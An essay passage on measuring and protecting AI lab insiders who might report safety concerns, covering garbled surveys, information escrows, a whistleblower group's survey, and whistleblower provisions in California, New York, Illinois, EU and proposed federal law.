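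Nobody verified the extra complaints. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers did not invent any, which is plausible given the stigma of reporting sexual harassment. But the three increases are almost the same in percentage points. Fear may have been hiding a similar number of victims of each type, or something in the garbled survey may have led a few workers in every hundred to say "yes" whatever the question.

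The wording may have affected the answers. Interviewers told workers in the garbled group that it was "safe to report an issue" and that they wouldn't be the only ones saying "yes". The script for the direct questions had no such lines, although the researchers promised confidentiality to everyone. So the experiment can't fully separate the effect of garbling from the effect of reassurance.

A larger trial, registered as *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026), could help. Its target is 5,377 workers at three to five factories. The researchers plan to compare a higher and a lower garbling rate, and to ask about fatal accidents, which workers should have little reason to hide from a survey. If garbling also increases reports of fatal accidents, the original result will look much weaker. The registration listed no results when the team last updated it in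 January 2026.

Even when garbled results are accurate, a company is limited in how it can act on them. A supervisor of seven who has never harassed anyone will still receive one or two false complaints on average. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the researchers' own summary, suggests training or a closer annual review for supervisors with complaints. It says that dismissal would need a separate investigation. Over time, supervisors might also threaten harsher punishments to offset the deniability, or workers might start making false accusations.

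### Do people overstate their support for leaders?

Surveys also ask employees whether they have confidence in the company's leaders. The closest large body of evidence on such questions is about governments. Blair and colleagues gathered list experiments from three decades and compared 264 of them with direct questions on the same subjects. In 21 tests of support for authoritarian regimes, people asked directly overstated their support by an average of 14.2 points, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects several numbers in the original paper.

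The distortion varies widely around the average. Blair and colleagues estimate that it is between 4.5 and 23.9 points in about half of such cases. Timothy Frye and colleagues, in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), used list experiments to estimate that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin in early 2015, which was within ten points of what people said when asked directly. Most of his support at the time was apparently sincere. In China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but estimates from list experiments were only 50% to 70%.

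People hardly distort their answers on some sensitive subjects. Blair and colleagues expected people to hide racial and religious prejudice but found little evidence that they did.

These comparisons measure fear only if people count the statements honestly and the sensitive statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. AI labs are also very different from dictatorships. But the variation is a good reason not to apply a standard discount to employees' answers. If 90% of staff told a surveyor that they trusted the chief executive, and companies resembled authoritarian states in this respect, a discount from the middle half of cases would put the true figure anywhere from 66% to 86%. People who sign a letter by name, such as the one from OpenAI's staff in support of Sam Altman, have even less protection than people who answer a survey.

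Where fear is mild, a direct question is often better, because the extra noise of a list experiment distorts the results more than the dishonesty it removes. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is likely to be more accurate only if direct answers are off by more than 5.6 points. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

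### Information escrows

In 2012, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed information escrows for people who would complain if they knew they weren't alone. An employee files a complaint about a manager with a trusted third party, who keeps it sealed until somebody else files a matching one, then releases both. If nobody does, the manager never learns of the complaint.

An escrow that releases complaints only when they match removes the risk of going first, but it doesn't help someone who is the only victim or witness. In Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that only 8% of teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment had a second, compared with 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. An escrow that matched sexual harassment complaints within teams would release nothing in 92 of every 100 affected teams, even if every victim used it. If the other eight teams had two victims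 each, and each victim had a 50% chance of using it, it would release complaints in about two of the 100 teams.

An escrow can find more matches if it accepts different kinds of complaint about the same manager. But two unrelated complaints corroborate each other less than two accounts of one event, and releasing them together may make each look stronger than it is.

At an AI lab, an escrow would suit five engineers who all heard an executive cancel a safety test and are each waiting for someone else to object. It wouldn't help an engineer who was the only one to notice that someone had altered the test log. It could also hold back an urgent warning until after the lab had released the model. The third party would need another route for urgent warnings, such as passing on a single complaint with the employee's consent. It would also have to check who was filing, or an executive could submit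 a fake complaint about himself to see whether that triggered the release of a real one.

### AIWI's survey of lab staff

AIWI's current survey asks employees at six labs what would stop them from speaking up, how their company assesses concerns, and which channels they know about. A core section takes about five minutes and an optional extension another ten. Coventry University's ethics board approved the structure and questions. The survey uses none of the methods above, so anonymity is the respondents' only protection.

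That makes it hard to tell whether respondents work at a lab. AIWI controls how it recruits people, asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey, and removes contradictory responses. These checks should catch pranksters and bots, but not a former employee or a manager who wants the company to look good, although AIWI reduces that temptation by not ranking companies.

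The checks also appear to conflict with the promise of anonymity. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" on its page, but further down it says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". This may mean that AIWI records timing and clicks but nothing about the person's device or location. A frightened employee who reads both statements could still decide not to take part.

Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. This probably persuades some people to start, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because the most frightened people may skip the most important questions. Suppose 100 people take part, 40 skip a question about retaliation, and 12 of the other 60 say they have experienced it. The reported rate would be 20%, but the true rate among the 100 could be from 12% to 52%.

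AIWI says it will publish a report. The only public results so far appear to come from an earlier survey, which Koch described on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, while the survey was still running. AIWI had sent a separate link for each company through its network and then made a public appeal. More than 90% of respondents could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. None felt confident that the government would understand their concerns or act on them.

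Koch gave percentages rather than numbers of people, and the reliability of a figure like "none" depends heavily on how many answered. Even if 20 randomly chosen employees all lack confidence in the government, as many as one in seven of their colleagues could still be confident in it.

AIWI's respondents were not a random sample either, which could skew different answers in different directions. People who hear about a survey through a whistleblowing group probably know more than their colleagues about where to get help, so the true share of employees who don't know may be above 90%. They may also be unusually distrustful of companies and governments, so the survey may overstate how common distrust is.

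### What would a better survey need?

The most useful addition would be a full staff list, so that a surveyor could choose people at random and know how many refused to answer. In Bangladesh the company wanted the survey, and 63% of the workers the researchers tried to contact took part. Nearly all of the rest could not be reached by phone, and hardly anyone refused.

An outside surveyor would also have to confirm that each answer came from someone on the list without learning who sent it. InfoQ's *An Overview of ANONIZE* describes a cryptographic system built to do this, which also stops one person from answering hundreds of times. It would be a much stronger check than AIWI's trivia questions.

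The questions should be about specific events, as they were in Bangladesh. "Has a manager told you to shorten or skip a required safety test in the past year?" is better than "Do you feel safe raising concerns?", because two employees could understand the second question very differently.

Garbling could then protect the answers, but the surveyor would have to choose where to do it. If the software garbles answers on the employee's own device, the surveyor never holds the true ones, and a court can't order anyone to hand them over. But the software would have to decide at random whether to change each "no" to a "yes", which makes estimates for small groups imprecise. In a safety team of 60 where three people have a complaint, the estimate would typically be off by about four people. If a central computer fixed the number of changes in advance, the estimate would typically be off by only one,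 but staff would have to trust whoever ran the computer. In Bangladesh, the employees surveyed also had to trust the interviewer, who heard every answer.

With a larger group, a survey could measure fear itself. Suppose 2,400 of a lab's 4,000 employees respond, half to direct questions and half to a garbled version. If 5% of the first group report a skipped test and the garbled answers imply 10% in the second, the five-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, even if the software changes answers by chance. The survey should also include a question that nobody has a reason to lie about, to check that garbling doesn't increase "yes" answers in general.

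If a company cooperates with a survey, managers who know the date can tell staff what to say, as happened at some garment factories before audits. A lab might also agree to cooperate only if it could see the results first, block publication or get a breakdown for every small team. The surveyor should settle the terms before collecting any answers and publish those terms with the results. If a lab refuses to cooperate, the surveyor could build a staff list from public profiles. The list would be incomplete, but using it would still be better than relying on volunteers.

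Labs may ask the surveyor not to name them, as the Bangladeshi manufacturer did. Combining results from several labs would keep each lab anonymous and give employees less reason to protect their own company's reputation, but outsiders then couldn't tell which lab had the problem. Garbling protects employees who are afraid to tell the truth, but it doesn't help with those who don't want to tell it. An employee with valuable shares may say that all is well even when nobody could trace the answer.

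A board that uses the results to decide which team to investigate could expose people again through its choice. Richter and Kusner's method of adding noise to the auditor's counts would reduce that risk, whether the choice is between teams or between companies. The method suits staff who trust the auditor but not their employer, while staff who trust neither need noise added to their answers before the auditor sees them.

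## Do legal protections make insiders less afraid?

Some AI insiders now have fairly strong legal protection if they tell a government official about an illegal act or an enormous danger. An employee who tells a reporter about careless but legal conduct at her lab has very little protection, and California's AI law doesn't cover contractors. Nobody has measured whether the new laws make AI staff more willing to speak. In one well-studied American scheme, employees who complained of retaliation nearly always lost, though there is also evidence that employers behave better when workers can sue.

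### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strongest protection is for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The text the Legislature passed forbids a developer to punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the act's transparency rules. The protection applies even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it.

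Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a cyberattack of any size that a person directs seems to count. An engineer who has found a worrying flaw can rarely say how many people it might kill, so the threshold could discourage her from reporting it.

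She may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her own managers or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

Employees who are not "covered" can't use the catastrophic-risk provision, but California's older labour law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency, including violations of SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to follow their own published safety frameworks. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025, a company could ignore its safety policy without necessarily breaking any law. Now a company that skips a review promised in its framework may be breaking the law, and any employee can report it. The requirement also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

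SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher who reported a danger to the Attorney General but also mishandled a confidential document. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her over the document anyway. A judge who thought this only 60% likely would have to rule against the company, although 60% is enough to win most civil cases.

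While a researcher's lawsuit continues, a court can order the company to stop retaliating, and it has to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding. If she wins, she can recover her legal fees. But the act's penalties of up to $1 million don't apply to retaliation. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for that, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

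Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, and must update the person who reported each month on what the company has done. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except that none of them is shown a report that accuses them. That exception would have helped someone in Ilya Sutskever's position, who expected Sam Altman to make a complaint disappear if he heard of it. But it doesn't stop another executive from warning the accused one, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to work out who wrote a report. If only covered employees can use the channel, the author is easier to identify because few people could have written the report.

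The standard for using the channel is also lower than the standard for protection. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but she can sue for retaliation under SB 53 only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could follow the company's procedure correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the act.

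### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains no protection for employees. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, but legislators removed the whole section. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still provides a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, which officials "may" review.

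New York insiders still have the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than SB 53 in two ways. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* counts former employees and individual contractors as employees. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law also covers serious dangers to public health or safety without requiring 50 potential victims.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53's whistleblower section but leaves out the rules on burden of proof, legal fees and court orders. It creates no right to sue, so an employee would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which already protects people who warn a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to the public.

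The Illinois law also amended that older act to bar retaliation against an employee for disclosing "in good faith" any violation of the new AI law. The neighbouring provisions on public dangers each specify a recipient, such as a court, an agency or a supervisor, but the new provision doesn't. A court might therefore decide that it protects someone who tells a journalist about a violation, although no court has ruled on it. Large developers don't have to follow their safety frameworks under Illinois law until 2028, so there will be fewer violations to disclose in the first year.

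The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it protects their relatives from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks protecting relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Since August 2026, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

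The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets insiders report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her if her employer found out, because a European office is neither the Attorney General nor a "federal authority".

### The federal bill

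No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would change that. It would cover former employees and contractors, and protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and managers. A reported danger would have to be "substantial and specific", but the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

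The bill also covers security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to some of OpenAI's directors was about that kind of weakness. For protection under SB 53, he would have had to connect the risk of theft to a catastrophe or to a breach of the act. The federal bill would have required him to show only that he reasonably believed the weakness was real and that the directors could act on it.

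An employee who won her case could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. Companies couldn't use a contract to take these rights away or force her into private arbitration. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, says 22 groups have backed the bill and argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements currently discourage insiders from going to the government.

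In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill as waiting in a Senate committee, with no action since the day it was introduced. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Three insiders

The differences are easiest to see by applying each law to three people: a safety researcher who reports a catastrophic risk to the state, a contractor who makes the same report, and an employee who tells a journalist or an outside evaluator about conduct that is reckless but legal.

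| Law | Safety researcher | Contractor | Employee who talks to a journalist or evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected | Not protected, unless a court treats them as an employee | Not protected |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Protected | Usually protected | Not protected |
| Illinois law from January 2027 | Protected | Depends on whether they count as an employee | Not protected |
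| EU directive | Protected if the risk involves a breach of EU law | Same as for the researcher | Not protected |
| Federal bill (not law) | Probably protected | Probably protected | Not protected |

SB 53 was originally meant to protect contractors too, but a California Legislature analysis lists "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the late changes to the bill. Labs often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses, so the people who find a danger may have no protection under SB 53 for reporting it. Board members aren't employees either, so Helen Toner could not have relied on SB 53 when she criticised Altman as a director of OpenAI.

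The third person's position matters most for what the public learns, because reporters and evaluators produce many of the accounts that outsiders read. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, while OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. Even if Korbak is right, SB 53 does not protect talking to METR. He would need to show that he also raised a covered concern with a manager or an official, and that OpenAI punished him for that.

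SB 53 stops a company from using a contract to block a covered employee's report to the authorities, but it would not void a promise not to criticize the company publicly, like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements.

AIWI supports the federal bill but wants it to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This change would bring American law closer to the European rule, but it might still not help in the typical case of a rushed safety test, where the danger is uncertain and the employee hasn't yet tried other channels.

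### What companies promise

Companies can protect people the law doesn't cover. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to make anyone keep such terms secret. Under that policy, Jeremy Schlatter would not have needed permission to say that OpenAI had released him. But the promise doesn't cancel separate confidentiality agreements.

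The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy lets employees read the rules without asking anyone at work, and at least one insider told AIWI that they were uncomfortable asking. Publication doesn't show that the policy works, though, and OpenAI published it after the scandal over its exit agreements.

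SB 53 partly solves that problem by requiring companies to give covered employees notice of their rights, either by displaying it at work or by sending it in writing every year and having them acknowledge it. Companies don't have to tell the public how their internal reporting channels work, so outsiders can't tell whether reports go to an independent investigator or to a lawyer who represents the company.

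*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to employers from the law firm Debevoise, suggests what a careful policy would contain. The firm says that investigators who know a whistleblower's name should keep it from others, that managers should learn what the law forbids, and that the company should consider consulting lawyers before it cuts off a complainant's access to its systems. It also recommends explaining to employees why the company decided against what they wanted, since they may have a valid concern but not know the reasons on the other side. Debevoise wants to keep its clients out of trouble, but most of these measures would also reassure a nervous employee.

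### Do protected employees win?

The best-known American figures come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by law professor Richard Moberly, covers more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to a judge within the Labor Department.

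These figures leave out settlements, which may include some of the strongest complaints, and some of the employees who lost were no doubt wrong about why their employer had punished them. But Moberly found that officials read the law narrowly and rejected many complaints because it didn't cover the employee or the report. This is a bad sign for SB 53, because nobody yet knows how many of a lab's staff count as "responsible for" managing the relevant risks. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team.

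The federal AI bill would use the same burden of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley, which favours employees but doesn't guarantee that they win. This burden of proof has become somewhat more useful to employees since Moberly's study. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS* that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower has to prove only that the report contributed to the punishment, not that the employer meant to retaliate.

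A law can also deter retaliation without many workers winning in court. In the states that Johnson and colleagues studied, employers seem to have taken more care once workers could sue over retaliatory firing. An AI company might likewise hesitate to dismiss a critic, and court records wouldn't show it. But its staff might not notice the change, since employees can't easily tell when a dismissal has been avoided.

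From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports received from covered employees. A low total could mean that employees saw few problems or that they were afraid to report them, so it would be hard to interpret without a survey asking how many had seen something reportable.

### Do cash awards bring better reports?

Financial awards seem to increase reporting. In the study of 216 corporate frauds mentioned earlier, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care workers can often claim a share of the money recovered when a company has defrauded the government. But the industries differ in other ways, and a false bill to a government programme may be easier for an employee to recognise than other frauds.

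*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests critics' worry that money attracts bad claims, using lawsuits that whistleblowers filed on the US government's behalf. When financial incentives were larger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, the Justice Department investigated them for longer, and a higher share ended with the government joining the case or the company settling. If the extra lawsuits had mostly been worthless, that share should have fallen.

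The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. According to Debevoise, these awards fell steeply to $60 million in the SEC's 2025 financial year, and the agency complained in its own report of frivolous claims for awards. One explanation for the fall is that officials have become stricter about whom they pay. An AI employee could qualify for an award by reporting that her company had misled investors, but not by reporting a dangerous shortcut that investors were never misled about.

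SB 53, the Illinois law and the federal AI bill don't offer whistleblowers an award. Copying the SEC's formula, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, wouldn't change much. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so the award would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo had about $2 million of equity at risk. An award large enough to matter to someone in his position would require much bigger penalties or a separate fund. The company could also use the award to attack the insider's account as financially motivated, as defence lawyers do with rewarded witnesses in criminal trials.

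### Weak claims and trade secrets

An employee who expects to lose her job might file a complaint first to gain protection, even without a cash reward. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment for *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). When participants could get protection just by claiming to believe that misconduct had occurred, they made more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports gave the participants playing prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to misconduct. Requiring firmer evidence for protection reduced the problem.

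The objection is therefore reasonable, though SB 53 already requires more than a sincere belief. The law also lets a company discipline an employee for unrelated conduct even while a court order protects her from retaliation. A stricter standard would deter some false reports, but it would also deter an engineer who has seen one alarming test result but can't get the others. Officials often most need to hear from someone like her, because they can demand the results she can't get.

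If a law doubled both true and false reports, each report would be about as reliable as before. Officials would learn of more real failures but would have twice as many reports to check. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that California's agencies have the expertise to check them, and notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal. Even with strong legal protection, an employee has less reason to risk reporting if she expects officials to do nothing.

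Trade secrets are a stronger objection to protecting leaks to journalists than to protecting reports to officials. An official can keep a report confidential, while a journalist has no duty to do so. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

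Outside evaluators may already work under confidentiality agreements, and a law could protect employees who give them safety information without also protecting public disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal "safe harbors" for evaluators alongside protection for whistleblowers, but SB 53 gives evaluators no protection from retaliation.

### Harm that the law doesn't reach

The federal bill's ban on retaliation covers threats, harassment and blacklisting as well as dismissal, and it still applies after someone has left. But it restricts only the whistleblower's current and former employers. If another lab reads about her and decides not to offer her an interview, it has probably broken no rule. A court also can't order colleagues to trust her, invite her to informal discussions or write papers with her.

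Compensation can also leave out part of the loss. Suppose a company unlawfully dismisses a researcher who earns $300,000 a year, and she finds an equally well-paid job two months later. Her lost pay is $50,000, which the federal bill would double to $100,000. If she had to leave AI safety because nobody in the field would hire her, she may have lost what she cared about most, and a court would struggle to value that in dollars.

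Even a good law could leave much of an insider's fear in place, as a rough calculation shows. An engineer might think that reporting carries a 10% risk of dismissal, which would cost her $2 million, and a 30% risk of informal penalties that she would pay $500,000 to avoid. Her expected loss would be $350,000. A law that halved the risk of dismissal, and let her recover half her losses if she were dismissed anyway, would reduce her expected loss to $200,000, of which $150,000 would come from the informal penalties.

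An engineer who mainly fears being left out therefore benefits less from a stronger legal claim than from not being identified. Anonymous channels, garbled surveys (which randomly change some answers) and auditors who ask everyone the same questions can all help keep insiders from being identified, and companies can offer them without a new law.
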